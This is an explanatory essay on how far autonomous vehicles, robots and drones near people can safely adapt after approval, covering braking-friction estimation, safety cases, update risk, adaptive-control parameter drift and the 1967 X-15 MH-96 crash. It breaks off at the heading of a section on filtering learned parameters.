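# Limits on adaptation in autonomous systems that operate near people

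## What adaptation is and why it is limited near people

An autonomous system is a machine that chooses and carries out physical actions without a person directing each one. Self-driving cars, warehouse robots, drones and some weapons qualify. Developers test these systems before use, but the systems then encounter roads, weather and people that the tests left out. Adaptation is any change in a system's behavior that results from what it encounters after it is approved for use. A system that cannot adapt tends to fail when conditions differ from those in the tests, but one that adapts a lot can end up behaving in ways nobody tested, and much of the risk then falls on bystanders.

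Consider a car that learns from its own trips how hard it can brake. The quantity it has to learn is the friction coefficient, written μ: the largest horizontal force the tyres can exert on the road, divided by the load pressing them onto it. Dry asphalt gives a value of roughly 0.8, ice perhaps 0.1. A car that brakes from speed v with all the grip available stops in a distance

d = v² / (2μg)

where g is the acceleration of gravity. Suppose the true value is 0.5 and the car has learned 0.6. At 50 km/h it counts on stopping in 16.4 metres and actually needs 19.7. If it starts braking at the last moment its estimate allows, it reaches the pedestrian still doing about 20 km/h. (In general the speed at that point is v√(1 − μ/m), where m is the learned value.)

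An error of 0.1 in the friction coefficient is realistic, maybe optimistic. *Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories* (Ojala, 2026) tested several common estimators on a simulated drive. The plain versions were off by 0.26 to 0.29 on average, versions that ignored moments when the tyres were hardly slipping by 0.10 to 0.14, and Ojala's own method, which processes the recording after the trip, by 0.05. Some of these errors are underestimates, which only make a car more cautious than necessary. But the simulated drive was deliberately full of sharp braking and steering, because grip can generally be measured only at its limit, and Ojala expects worse results from ordinary driving. The car therefore learns least from gentle trips, while the pedestrian depends on the estimate when the car needs all its grip.

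A system that does not adapt is not obviously safer. Hariharan, Basiri and Singh (2026) report in *Binary Road Surface Classification Using Machine Learning on Production Vehicle Signals* that current emergency braking systems calculate the time to a collision as if the road were dry, to avoid false alarms. On snow, that fixed assumption can be less accurate than any of Ojala's estimators was on average. *Autonomous Emergency Braking With Driver-In-The-Loop* (2024) describes an alternative in which the car estimates the maximum friction as it drives, by varying the torque sent to individual wheels while still following the driver's input.

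### Four kinds of adaptation

"The car learns" can mean several things, and they differ in what changes and how fast:

- Estimates of the present situation change within milliseconds. Where is the pedestrian, and how slippery is this stretch of road?
- Controller parameters change over seconds. These are the numbers that turn a wanted motion into commands, such as how much steering torque produces how much turn.
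- A learned model's weights, the numbers that training sets inside a neural network, change over hours to months.
- The task or its limits (the destination, the top speed, the permitted area) change whenever people reset them, or whenever the system does so itself, if its designers allow that.

Many autonomous systems adapt by updating estimates of their situation. Jones (2025) reported in *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* that the robotaxi company Waymo runs both fast and slow models to predict what other road users will do. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) adds that its cars adjust speed, acceleration and braking when they detect lower traction, and share what they gather with the rest of the fleet in the city. A mobile robot revises its estimate of its own position as it moves, and a homing weapon revises its estimate of where the target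 is. This is the least contentious kind of adaptation, because the rule that connects an estimate to an action stays as the developers tested it. They can test that rule beforehand on the whole range of possible estimates, but they cannot ensure that the estimate will be right in use. If a braking estimate is wrong, a safety filter that checks each action against it will pass unsafe actions.

Controller parameters already change in privately owned cars. One example is openpilot, driver-assistance software from comma.ai. According to its release notes, *openpilot 0.9.0*, average values for a car model were not good enough because the response to steering also depends on tyre wear, tyre pressure, road quality and the steering column. The software therefore learns a steering factor and a friction value (friction in the steering response, not tyre grip) for each car as it is driven, and saves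 them at the end of a route for the next one.

The company instead retrains openpilot's driving model centrally and sends the new weights to all cars in a software release, called a fleet update. By that release, retraining took 36 hours, down from about a week. Robots mostly run pretrained models too. *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (Grover, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes designs that split fast control on the robot from slower reasoning. Limited memory partly explains why robots' weights usually stay fixed during use. A model with seven billion weights needs about 14 gigabytes of memory just to run, which is close to or beyond what a common robot computer can spare, and training takes more. Some research vehicles do use online learning, in which the system changes its own learned parameters while in use. Toyota Research Institute's *Drifting with Unknown Tires* (2024) presents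 a production car that learns a neural-network model of itself as it drives, so that it can hold a controlled drift after changes to the vehicle have made the original model inaccurate. This case also shows that the timescales above are rough.

People still largely decide the tasks and limits of autonomous systems. Waymo's staff decide which local conditions its cars will operate in. For an autonomous weapon, people set mission parameters that specify the targets, area, duration and number of engagements.

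### The dilemma

A frozen model, whose learned parameters do not change between approved software releases, becomes outdated as the world changes. In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several incidents in which cars drove past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*).

Engineers call the general problem distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which developers trained or tested a system and those in which it now operates. For example, Hariharan and colleagues built a classifier that labels the road "grip" or "slip" from signals such as wheel speed and acceleration, using about 20 hours of driving on dry or damp roads and 10 on snow and ice. All the data came from one electric vehicle platform on winter tyres, and they excluded wet roads. One version caught 92% of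 the slippery samples in testing, but that result is little guide to how it would perform on summer tyres in heavy rain. The figure may be too high even for conditions like those in the data, because overlapping samples from the same drive could appear in both the training and the test sets, a weakness the researchers acknowledge.

Shift can also begin inside the machine. Grover and colleagues count the gradual decay of calibration, position estimates and clock synchronisation among the main barriers to long deployments. This decay alters a model's inputs, so even a model that never changes can behave differently in its second year.

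The usual defence against shifts in conditions is to restrict the system to an operational design domain, the set of roads, places, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it has approval to operate. When Waymo was preparing for colder cities, a spokesman told Smart Cities Dive that it would pause operations if the weather fell outside the scope of its technology. This works for a shift that somebody foresaw and that the company or the car can detect. It helps much less when a ramp closed overnight on a road well inside the domain.

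Letting the model change addresses the shift directly but weakens the evidence behind the approval. That evidence is usually part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the learning car, the claim might be that it stops for pedestrians on city streets at up to 50 km/h, and the evidence might be track tests on several surfaces plus a bound on the error in μ. Each of those results came from a particular version of the software, so if the estimator is replaced, the argument relies on measurements of software the car no longer uses.

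A software update can quickly make a safety measurement obsolete. In 2018 the magazine Consumer Reports found that Tesla's Model 3 took 152 feet to stop from 60 mph, according to Fortune (2018), and withheld its recommendation. Krisher (2018) reported in *Consumer Reports recommends 'buy' for Tesla Model 3* that a wireless update to the antilock braking software then cut that distance by 19 feet. This update improved the braking, but one that lengthened the stopping distance would also have made the first measurement obsolete.

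Extensive experience with a system does not remove the difficulty of judging a changed version. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, which is good evidence about the versions that drove them. Waymo treats this record as retrospective validation and uses its safety case to judge readiness. When a version changes, the company has to argue how much of the record still applies, and the argument gets harder as the change gets bigger.

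Verification checks whether a system meets its specification. Validation, as the word is used here, checks whether a system that meets its specification does what people need in the real setting. Thubron reports in *NHTSA opens investigation into Waymo after robotaxi hits child near school* that when a power cut darkened San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, Waymo's cars treated junctions as four-way stops, the standard procedure, but clusters of them still stood motionless at intersections. Testing whether the software selects the four-way-stop rule when signals fail is verification, and the cars would apparently have passed. Testing whether a whole fleet following that rule keeps traffic moving across a dark city is validation. Adaptation makes both harder, but especially validation, because a computer can rerun a fixed list of checks after every change, whereas evidence from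 real streets takes time to collect.

One research response is *Bridging Offline Design and Online Adaptation in Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, a project at the University of Pennsylvania's GRASP Lab. It aims to design systems offline that are provably robust to "known unknowns", and then to have them detect and adapt to "unknown unknowns" once deployed. The project promises safety against unknown unknowns only "when possible", which seems appropriately cautious.

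### Sorting adaptations by their effect on the safety case

Some changes disturb a safety case far more than others. Diemert and Weber proposed a way to sort them, which they restate in *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023). They define a safety-critical self-adaptive system by three conditions. First, it handles change and uncertainty with little or no human help (the "external principle"). Second, it consists of a managed system, which does the work in the world, and a managing system, which adapts the managed system through a feedback loop (the "internal principle"). Third, the managed system is safety-critical, meaning its failure could hurt someone. In the learning car, the brakes and their controller are the managed system, and the software that revises the controller's settings is the managing system.

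Each candidate configuration that the managing system generates is an adaptation option. The classes run as follows, with the braking examples added for illustration:

- Type 0, non-interference, leaves safety-critical functions alone. The car learns what cabin temperature its owner likes.
- Type I, static assurance, does affect safety-critical functions, but the assurance is settled in advance. The car switches between a dry-road and a snow braking profile, and its engineers have already made the case for each.
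- Type II also affects safety-critical functions and lies between Types I and III. A car that may tune its braking only inside a range its engineers cleared beforehand looks like a natural candidate.
- Type III requires the system to assess options at run time and to write the results into a dynamic safety case as part of adapting. A car that trained a new braking model overnight would have to test it, and update the argument for its own safety, before driving off.

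The same kind of adaptation can fall under more than one of these types. A change in controller parameters, for example, can be Type I or Type III, depending on when the assurance work happens. Diemert and Weber also allow a system to return to an earlier configuration, provided the operating conditions for that configuration hold. A car whose new settings work badly in winter therefore cannot safely return to its summer settings.

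The scheme has two limits. It assumes that the adaptive machinery works as intended, so it would still classify a comfort feature as Type 0 even if the feature overloaded the computer that runs the brakes. The internal principle also suits a car with a separate tuning program much better than it suits a single network that changes its own weights, where it is hard to tell which part manages which.

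### What nearness to people adds

All of this would also apply to a machine working alone, but people nearby leave less time to correct a mistake. On January 23, 2026, a child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California, into the path of an empty Waymo car. The car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her, according to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), and she reported minor injuries. Braking at 0.8 g, a car sheds that much speed in about six-tenths of a second and three metres. In that time, the car can usefully update only its situation estimates, so it must already have learned what it needs to know about its brakes and about school streets.

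Some estimates are too slow even for less sudden events. The grip classifier that Hariharan and colleagues built smooths its output to keep it stable, which delays it by around three seconds. A car at 50 km/h covers some 42 metres in that time, more than twice the stopping distance in the braking example above.

People are also hard to predict, so the machine has to make assumptions about what they will do. *Updating Safety Online*, a university lecture by Bajcsy on robot safety, compares two such assumptions for a vehicle merging into traffic. The vehicle abandons the merge if it plans for the worst the other driver could do, but completes it if it plans according to how well the driver's behaviour has matched its model so far. The second approach makes the vehicle more useful, but its safety then depends on a model of someone who may do something new.

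The open question in the Santa Monica collision is how much the car should have assumed before the child was visible. Waymo says a peer-reviewed model puts the impact at about 14 mph for a fully attentive human driver in the same situation, but that comparison covers only the response after she appeared. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, opened a broader investigation that includes the car's earlier behavior. Its *ODI Resume* (2026) describes the issue as whether the car exercised appropriate caution given the school, the hour and the children around. A careful driver slows down on such a street before seeing anyone run, which is also a kind of adaptation, and one bystanders would want more of.

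The last difference is consent. An owner who switches on openpilot's experimental mode could have read that it is an alpha feature and will make frequent mistakes, and the company tells that owner to stay ready to take over. A person on the crossing ahead has had no such warning and can't turn the mode off. Consent matters most when a car learns by trial. A car generally has to brake or steer close to the limit to find out how much grip a road offers, and on a closed track everyone exposed to that experiment has agreed to run it.

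## Arguments for allowing more or less adaptation

A machine that breaks in use may have to adapt before anyone can repair it. If a drone chips a propeller, one corner produces less lift than the controller predicts, and the drone may fall on someone below unless the controller can correct that prediction. Toyota's drifting car, which learns a model of itself as it drives, suggests that a machine can relearn in this way while moving.

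Unfamiliar conditions give a similar reason to adapt. *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems* (Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues, 2023) describes work for the US Navy on using cameras to track activity on aircraft carrier decks. Its tests used a much simpler task, reading digits rotated further and further from the angles the software had learned. A classifier trained on digits turned by up to 10 degrees read every digit correctly at 10 to 20 degrees, but only 22% at 90 to 120. Online learning kept a group of such classifiers accurate well outside its original range when the images changed slowly, but made no significant difference when they changed quickly. Adaptation may therefore help more with gradual changes, such as tyre wear, than with sudden ones, such as a ramp closing overnight.

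Online learning also brought risks. Nobody labels the images that arrive in use, so the system treats its confident answers as correct and can reinforce its mistakes. It can also get worse at what it learned earlier.

### RAND's deployment model

The argument with the largest numbers behind it is that early deployment saves lives. In its best-known version, RAND's *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves compared allowing automated cars on sale once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. In the long term, waiting never led to fewer deaths under any conditions they tried, and in some cases it led to more than half a million additional deaths. In the short term, early release led to fewer deaths under "nearly all conditions", according to a passage quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner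 could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017).

Leaving aside any extra travel the cars cause, the core of such a calculation is

lives saved in a year = M × a × (h − r)

where M is the total miles driven, a is the share driven by automated cars, and h and r are the deaths per mile with human and automated drivers. Waiting keeps a at zero for years. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) gives a pair of examples. If the cars go on sale in 2020 at 10% safer and reach about 90% safer by 2035, they save 1.1 million American lives by 2070. If regulators hold them back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect, they save 580,000.

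In these examples, the cars on the road become nearly perfect only about five years before the ones held back. Much of the extra half million therefore seems to come from people having the cars sooner, and less from the cars learning faster. Kalra and Groves (2017) also make clear in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* that the model does not predict how fast safety improves, because the user supplies that rate.

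The paper does argue that rapid improvement without wide deployment is implausible. Waymo's record raises some doubt about this. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, cites a study by Kusano and colleagues that found 80% fewer injury crashes than human benchmarks after 7.1 million driverless miles. After 271.3 million miles, Waymo puts the reduction at 82%. The two studies used somewhat different benchmarks, but the company had apparently gained most of its safety advantage while its fleet was small. This took years, though, as the project started in 2009 and opened its driverless service to the public in 2020.

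Recent figures don't show much learning either. Waymo reported 0.71 injury crashes per million miles up to December 2025. Subtracting those totals from the ones up to June 2026 leaves about 100 million newly counted miles, with roughly 0.6 injury crashes per million. But the human benchmark also fell, from 3.90 to about 3.55, because the mix of places had changed. Waymo's crash rate went from 82% below the human benchmark to 83% below it, a difference that could easily be chance. Updates may still have helped a lot, for instance by keeping performance steady as the service expanded. Waymo pools all its software releases in these figures because splitting them would weaken the statistics, so outsiders can't tell which updates helped.

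Tesla's robotaxis in Austin show no clear improvement. Jacobs counted nine crashes in about 500,000 miles between July and November 2025, with safety monitors on board, in *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*. Jalopnik's *Tesla's Texas Robotaxis Crash 4 Times More Often Than A Human Driver* counted 14 in about 800,000 miles by January 2026. The crash rate was flat on these mileage figures, and 14 crashes are too few to show a trend. Jalopnik concluded that the cars were getting worse, because 36% of the crashes happened in the last two months, but those months also accounted for about 37% of the miles.

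RAND's case for early deployment therefore holds up better than its assumption that cars need wide deployment to improve. It also supports fleet updates far more than online learning, since a company can collect data from every car and still test each new version before release. Kalra herself favored a threshold somewhere between just better than average and nearly perfect, because a backlash after one crash could halt the industry. (Her spouse was then president of Nuro, which develops autonomous vehicles. RAND says that neither he nor his employers influenced the work.)

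### Objections to more adaptation

Bystanders have not agreed to exploration, in which a system tries an action partly to find out what happens. A car that brakes hard in traffic to measure grip makes the driver behind it part of a test.

In medicine, researchers normally need a person's consent before exposing them to a risk for the sake of knowledge. One reply is that human drivers also learn on public roads, and the public agrees to this through licensing laws. Bystanders may also benefit. By Waymo's count, its cars have had 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had over the same distance. That is a good reason to allow the cars on the road, but a weaker defence of exploration. If a company could have learned the same thing on a test track, the pedestrian got nothing in return for the extra risk. Some things, such as how crowds behave around a stopped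 car, are hard to learn on a track. Emergency medicine may offer a model for these cases. US rules let researchers enrol some patients who cannot consent, but only after consulting the community and publishing their plans.

A second worry is that a shared update can put the same fault in every car at once. Suppose a change has a 1% chance of being faulty and a company has 4,000 cars. If each car learns separately, about 40 end up with a fault, and almost never more than 60. If all of them receive the same update, the average is still 40, but there is a 1% chance that all 4,000 cars are faulty and a 99% chance that none are.

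Supporters of shared learning reply that a shared fault is easier to find and fix. A fault that might take years to show up in one car shows up within a day among four thousand, and the company can then correct or withdraw them all. In May 2026 Waymo paused freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to fix how its cars handled construction sites. According to Tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, federal data showed no Waymo incidents connected with freeway construction in Phoenix. Separate learning avoids the worst case but leaves 40 different faults to find.

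Adaptation can also make it unclear who is responsible for harm, because nobody chose the exact behavior that caused it. Melo e Silva argues that adaptive AI undermines auditing and control, and is fundamentally incompatible with critical systems. The concern about auditing is reasonable, but the argument goes too far if it rules out every machine that revises an estimate, and a frozen model can fail too. In the design by Goodman and colleagues, new weights can replace old ones only after passing performance checks, and a setting determines whether a human supervisor must also approve them. If approval is required, a particular person accepted the change, and even if it isn't, someone chose the checks and the setting. A court could hold the operator liable on that basis. Liability would compensate a victim, but investigators would still need a record of each change to explain a crash.

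### Standards of acceptable risk

Even people who agree on the facts can disagree about how much risk to accept. Three standards are common:

- Better than a human driver on balance: total harm must be lower than if people drove the same miles.
- As low as reasonably practicable: whoever creates a risk must keep reducing it until a further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. This comes from British safety law.
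- No group made worse off: the risk must not rise for pedestrians, cyclists or any other group, even if the total falls.

Several sources support the human standard. Blumenthal and Fraade-Blanar (2020) argue that winning public trust requires at least matching the safety people expect of conventional vehicles. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, reported in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers. Jonathan Adkins, who heads GHSA, an association of state highway safety offices, responded in *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people had expected these cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the human record. Streetsblog (2026) covered the same study but called the human bar "way too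 low".

That bar also includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo uses an attentive, unimpaired driver as a benchmark when it tests how its cars avoid collisions, but it can't easily calculate that driver's crash rate because nobody knows how many miles people drive while attentive and unimpaired.

The human standard hardly limits adaptation in a system that is already much safer than humans. Waymo's cars have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, so an update could increase their crash rate fivefold and they would still meet the standard.

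A single update can meet one of the three standards and fail another. Suppose a fleet of cars learns to brake more smoothly and spend less time behind cyclists. Rear-end crashes fall, but the cars now pass cyclists more closely. The invented figures below show injuries per year over the same distance.

| | Human drivers | Fleet before update | Fleet after update |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in cars | 60 | 14 | 9 |
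| Pedestrians | 25 | 3 | 3 |
| Cyclists | 15 | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 100 | 20 | 17 |

On balance, the update passes easily against either human drivers or the previous version. Cyclists are better off than they would be among human drivers but worse off than they were with the previous version, so whether the update passes the group standard depends on the baseline. The previous version seems the fairer baseline for an adaptive system, since leaving the software alone was an option. Under the practicability standard, the answer depends on what else the engineers could do. If a minimum passing distance would protect cyclists and lengthen each trip by a few seconds, the engineers have to add it before release.

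*Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) summarises the philosopher Patrick Lin's view that a fall in total deaths across a whole fleet may still be unethical if one group's safety comes at another's expense, for example if cyclists' deaths rise. The difficulty is partly practical, because smaller groups have fewer crashes, which makes the comparison noisier. IIHS found that Waymo crashed 4% more often than human drivers in Austin, but the sample was small. Waymo's later figures for the city show 84% fewer injury crashes, although that is a different measure. A regulator who demanded proof for every group in every city would block almost any change, including good ones.

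Totals can also hide who benefits. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes involved a car with no passengers. Empty seats account for about 42% of the apparent gap between automated and human-driven cars in how often a crash injures someone. Waymo replies that airbag deployments, which don't depend on whether anyone is inside, have fallen about as much as injury crashes.

### When an update is worth its risk

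The speed of finding faults limits how much change is justified. For example, in a fleet that drives one million miles a month, an update that removes 0.06 incidents a month (about 9% of Waymo's injury-crash rate) and stays in use for three months saves 0.18 incidents. If the update also has a 10% chance of containing a fault that adds one incident a month until someone finds it, the expected harm reaches 0.18 incidents when finding the fault takes 1.8 months. The update does more harm than good if detection takes longer than that.

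If finding the fault takes T months, the expected harm is 0.1 × 1 × T. The update pays only if

0.1 × T < 0.18, so T < 1.8 months.

In general, an update reduces the expected number of incidents if T < bH / (pc), where T is the number of months taken to find a fault, b the number of incidents the update prevents per month, H the number of months it is in use, p the chance that it has a fault, and c the number of incidents a fault adds per month. If the update is withdrawn once the fault is found, its benefit ends too, and the limit on T in this example drops slightly, to about 1.7 months.

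A fleet that started at Waymo's rate would have about 1.6 injury crashes per million miles with the fault, still less than half the human rate. A regulator who checked only whether the cars were safer than human drivers would not order the company to undo the update.

The fault would be hard to detect in time from crash counts alone. Over 1.8 months, the fleet would average about one injury crash without the fault and about three with it, but a fleet without the fault would still have three or more in roughly one such period in ten. The company therefore needs earlier signs, such as near misses and sudden braking. Detection would be even harder for outsiders, because most US operators other than Waymo don't publish their driverless mileage. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, says the current data system isn't good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion.

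Frequent updates are easier to justify for a large fleet than for a small one, provided that somebody is watching for faults. At ten million miles a month, the benefit and the harm both grow tenfold, so the limit stays at 1.8 months, but signs of a fault accumulate ten times as fast.

The same calculation suggests criteria for judging an adaptation. The most direct is how quickly a fault can be detected. Reversibility matters because the harm continues until the old behavior is back, so T has to include the time needed to undo the change. Engineers can restore a saved software version fairly quickly, but if a car has overwritten its old weights and nobody kept a copy, there may be nothing to restore. Severity also matters. If the fault causes crashes ten times as harmful as those the update prevents, the limit shrinks from 1.8 months to about five days. Even five days may be too long for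 an error that could kill many people at once, in which case engineers would have to rule the error out before release.

The remaining criterion is who bears the error. A single total doesn't show this, so developers would have to repeat the calculation for each group they can identify. In the cycling example, the update benefits people in cars but leaves cyclists worse off even when it works exactly as intended. Because b is negative for cyclists, no detection time is short enough to make the update worthwhile for them.

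## Limiting which parameters can change and how far

Engineers can rule out some errors before release by deciding which controller parameters may change and within what limits. The oldest way of doing this is adaptive control, in which a controller with a fixed structure tunes a few parameters according to its tracking error, the gap between what the machine does and what it should be doing. The US Air Force was studying such controllers for aircraft in 1956, so this kind of adaptation has a longer record of proofs and failures than most.

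### A controller that tunes one number

Suppose a drone has to fly along a straight line beside a road, and let x be its distance to one side of that line, in metres. It moves according to

dx/dt = ax + u + d

where u is the sideways speed that the controller commands, d is the sideways drift that the wind causes, and a describes what the drone does if nobody corrects it. (If a is positive, an error grows by itself.) The designers know the form of this equation but not the value of a. Their controller steers back in proportion to the error, u = −Kx, and it raises the gain K for as long as any error remains:

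dK/dt = gx²

Here g sets how fast the controller adapts.

With no wind, a short proof shows that this works. Pick any positive number k and let K* = a + k, which is a gain high enough to bring the drone back to the line. Then define

V = x²/2 + (K − K*)²/(2g)

which combines the squared tracking error with the squared distance between the gain and K*. As time passes, the first term changes at the rate (a − K)x² and the second at the rate (K − K*)x². The K's cancel when the two are added, leaving

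dV/dt = (a − K*)x² = −kx²

V can never rise, so neither the error nor the gain can grow without limit. V also can't fall below zero, so it can decrease only by a finite amount, and the error must shrink to zero. The controller doesn't need the values of a or K*, which appear only in the proof, and the gain may not settle at K*. For example, if a = 0, g = 10 and the drone starts one metre off the line with a gain of 1, the gain settles at √11, or about 3.3.

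### How a steady wind ruins the proof

Now add a steady crosswind that pushes the drone sideways at 1 metre per second, so that d = 1. The drone comes to rest where its correction balances the wind, at x = 1/K. The error therefore never reaches zero, and the gain never stops rising. Putting x = 1/K into the adaptation rule gives dK/dt = 10/K², and so

K³ ≈ 1 + 30t

with t in seconds. Engineers call this parameter drift. The proof fails because the wind adds a term to the rate of change of V, which becomes −kx² + x. That is positive whenever x lies between 0 and 1/k, as it does once the gain has passed K*.

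Drift does harm because sensors, computers and motors all take time. In equations without that delay, the gain would reach about 48 after an hour, and the drone would fly closer and closer to its line. If the controller acts on where the drone was 0.2 seconds ago, the loop is stable only while K × 0.2 is less than π/2, which means K below 7.85. The gain reaches that limit in about 16 seconds. The drone then starts swinging from side to side roughly every 0.8 seconds, wider each time. It doesn't recover, because a bigger error raises the gain faster.

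This doesn't show up in the average error, which falls from a metre to 13 centimetres over those 16 seconds. Anyone judging the drone by how well it follows the line would think the adaptation was going very well.

In the early 1980s Charles Rohrs and colleagues at MIT showed that the standard adaptive controllers of the time, which came with stability proofs, could fail in much the same way. They applied a controller designed for a machine as simple as the drone above to one that also had fast internal motion, which a designer might reasonably have left out of the model. The extra motion delays the response enough that any fixed gain above about 17 makes the loop unstable. In their simulations, a small persistent disturbance was enough to make the gains drift until the loop became unstable. The proofs were mathematically correct, but they assumed that the model left nothing out, which is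 never quite true of a real machine.

### What a cap needs

The simplest fix is to cap the gain at 5. The general method is called projection. The parameters move freely inside a permitted set, and at its edge the controller drops whatever part of an update points outwards. In the example, the gain reaches its cap after about four seconds and stays there, and the drone flies steadily 20 centimetres off its line. That is about 7 centimetres farther off than the uncapped drone is just before it goes unstable.

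The original proof also still holds with projection, provided K* is no higher than the cap. At the cap, V changes at the rate (a − 5)x², which is at least as negative as −kx².

But capping the gain at 5 is only safe under assumptions about the machine. The delay has to stay below 0.31 seconds, because the loop becomes unstable when the gain times the delay reaches π/2, or about 1.57. If the delay is 0.2 seconds as expected, each command may have up to 1.57 times its expected effect. Those two margins can't both be used in full. A delay of 0.25 seconds is acceptable alone, and so is a command that works 1.3 times as strongly as expected, but together they make the loop unstable (1.3 × 5 × 0.25 = 1.63). The drone also must not be too unstable to begin with. If a is 6, no gain up to 5 can stabilize it.

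The cap keeps the loop stable, but it doesn't keep the drone close to its line. In a crosswind of 3 metres per second the drone would sit 60 centimetres to one side, which matters more to someone standing at the roadside than stability does. If the wind is faster than the drone's top sideways speed, no gain will keep it on its line. The system therefore needs a separate check on its actions as well as limits on its parameters.

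A softer alternative to a cap is to let the gain leak away, by changing the rule to dK/dt = gx² − λK. With λ = 0.1, the gain in the example settles at about 4.6 and needs no cap. But the settling point depends on the wind, and at 3 metres per second it would be 9.7, well past the point of instability. Leakage therefore suits disturbances whose size the designers can bound. A cap limits the gain in any wind, which seems worth some lost accuracy for a system near people.

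A cap helps a safety case mainly by making the range of behavior small enough to examine. Engineers can test the drone at every gain from 1 to 5 before anyone flies it, so the adaptation could qualify as Type II in Diemert and Weber's scheme. Testing quickly gets harder as parameters are added. Ten test values for each of twelve parameters make a trillion combinations. Even testing them all would not be enough, because a controller can be stable at every fixed setting and still become unstable when the settings change fast.

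### The X-15 crash

On November 15, 1967, US Air Force pilot Michael Adams died when his X-15, an experimental rocket plane, broke up while returning from the edge of space. According to *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014), it was the only aerospace accident as of 2014 to have killed the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

The X-15 flew through such different conditions that no single gain was ideal. At low altitude, a small movement of the tail had a large effect, while at 250,000 feet there was almost no air for the tail to push against. The pilot selected the gains on two of the three planes. The third had an adaptive controller, the MH-96, which set its own gains.

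According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the MH-96 raised its gain until the control loop was on the verge of instability, a level the engineers called the critical gain. A circuit called the gain changer measured how strongly the loop was oscillating at its natural frequency. It cut the gain if the oscillation exceeded a preset level and raised it otherwise. As a result, the designers did not have to measure airspeed and air density, or know the X-15's aerodynamics accurately in advance.

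The system did well on most of its 65 flights. It damped the plane's swings much earlier in re-entry than the fixed-gain system did, and in the same report a pilot judged it "vastly superior" in re-entry and outside the atmosphere. In other parts of the flight, the pilots noticed little difference.

The weak point was the measurement of oscillation, which could fail in two ways, according to Thompson and Welsh's *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*. Turbulence, electrical noise or the pilot's stick movements could contain the frequency that the gain changer measured, causing it to cut the gain too far. A large, slow signal could saturate the electronics and hide the oscillation, letting the gain climb past the critical value.

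Adams's flight went wrong in both ways. A minute after launch, a motor in a wingtip experiment began to arc, and the electrical noise drove the gains down. In the atmosphere this would hardly have mattered, since the plane still handled acceptably at minimum gain. But the MH-96 also used the gain to control the small rockets that steered the plane in thin air, arming them when the gain rose to 90% and disarming them when it fell to 60%. As a result, the rockets were off for nearly all of the unpowered arc over the top, and nothing in the cockpit showed Adams that they were off.

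Adams switched to manual control of the rockets but apparently misread his attitude display and turned the plane away from its direction of travel. The plane went out of control at 230,000 feet and nearly five times the speed of sound (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014, *The X-15 3-65 Accident*). During the spin that followed, his large commands and the plane's fast rotation masked the oscillation, so the gains rose to their maximum.

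The plane came out of the spin at about 120,000 feet. As it fell into thicker air, the pitch gain should have dropped, but it stayed high. The tail surfaces began sweeping back and forth at their top speed of 26 degrees per second. Because the same surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, Adams lost control of both. According to the timeline in Barshi, Statler and Orr's *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, the plane began to break up 17 seconds after this oscillation started.

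The MH-96's maximum gain didn't protect the X-15, because a maximum that suits thin air is far too high for thick air. In the drone example, entering thicker air corresponds to commands suddenly having many times their expected effect. To protect the X-15, the maximum would have had to fall as the air thickened, which would have required air measurements that the designers were glad not to need. NASA's 1971 report also mentions two flights on which the plane briefly became uncontrollable in roll, partly because the pitch gain was at its maximum and far above the critical value.

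Many other things contributed to the crash. Nobody had tested the wingtip experiment at high altitude before installing it. According to NASA (2015), the engineers had flown it at lower altitudes without trouble and assumed it would work at any altitude. The attitude display had two modes that were easy to confuse. Ground controllers saw erratic data and knew warning lights were on, but kept telling Adams he was in good shape. Barshi and colleagues think the flight would very likely have been recoverable if the controllers had aborted it. They also think the final oscillation probably would not have happened if Adams had switched off the adaptive system when he took manual control, as he was supposed to.

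Thompson and Welsh conclude that the crash can't be blamed on the adaptive concept alone, but that it "cannot be absolved" either. That seems fair, if anything generous. The MH-96 was working as designed both when it disarmed the rockets that would have resisted the turn and when it later drove the oscillation that destroyed the plane after it had come out of its spin.

When NASA returned to adaptive control for its Space Launch System rocket, it gave the adaptive component a smaller role. A fixed-gain controller flies the rocket, and the adaptive component increases the response when the tracking error is excessive and reduces it when unwanted frequencies appear. NASA tested this system on an F/A-18 jet in 2013, over more than 100 trajectories that imitated the rocket's. The engineers kept the algorithm simple enough to analyse with the classical measures of stability margin, partly because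 of NASA's experience with the X-15.

### Filtering what the controller has learned

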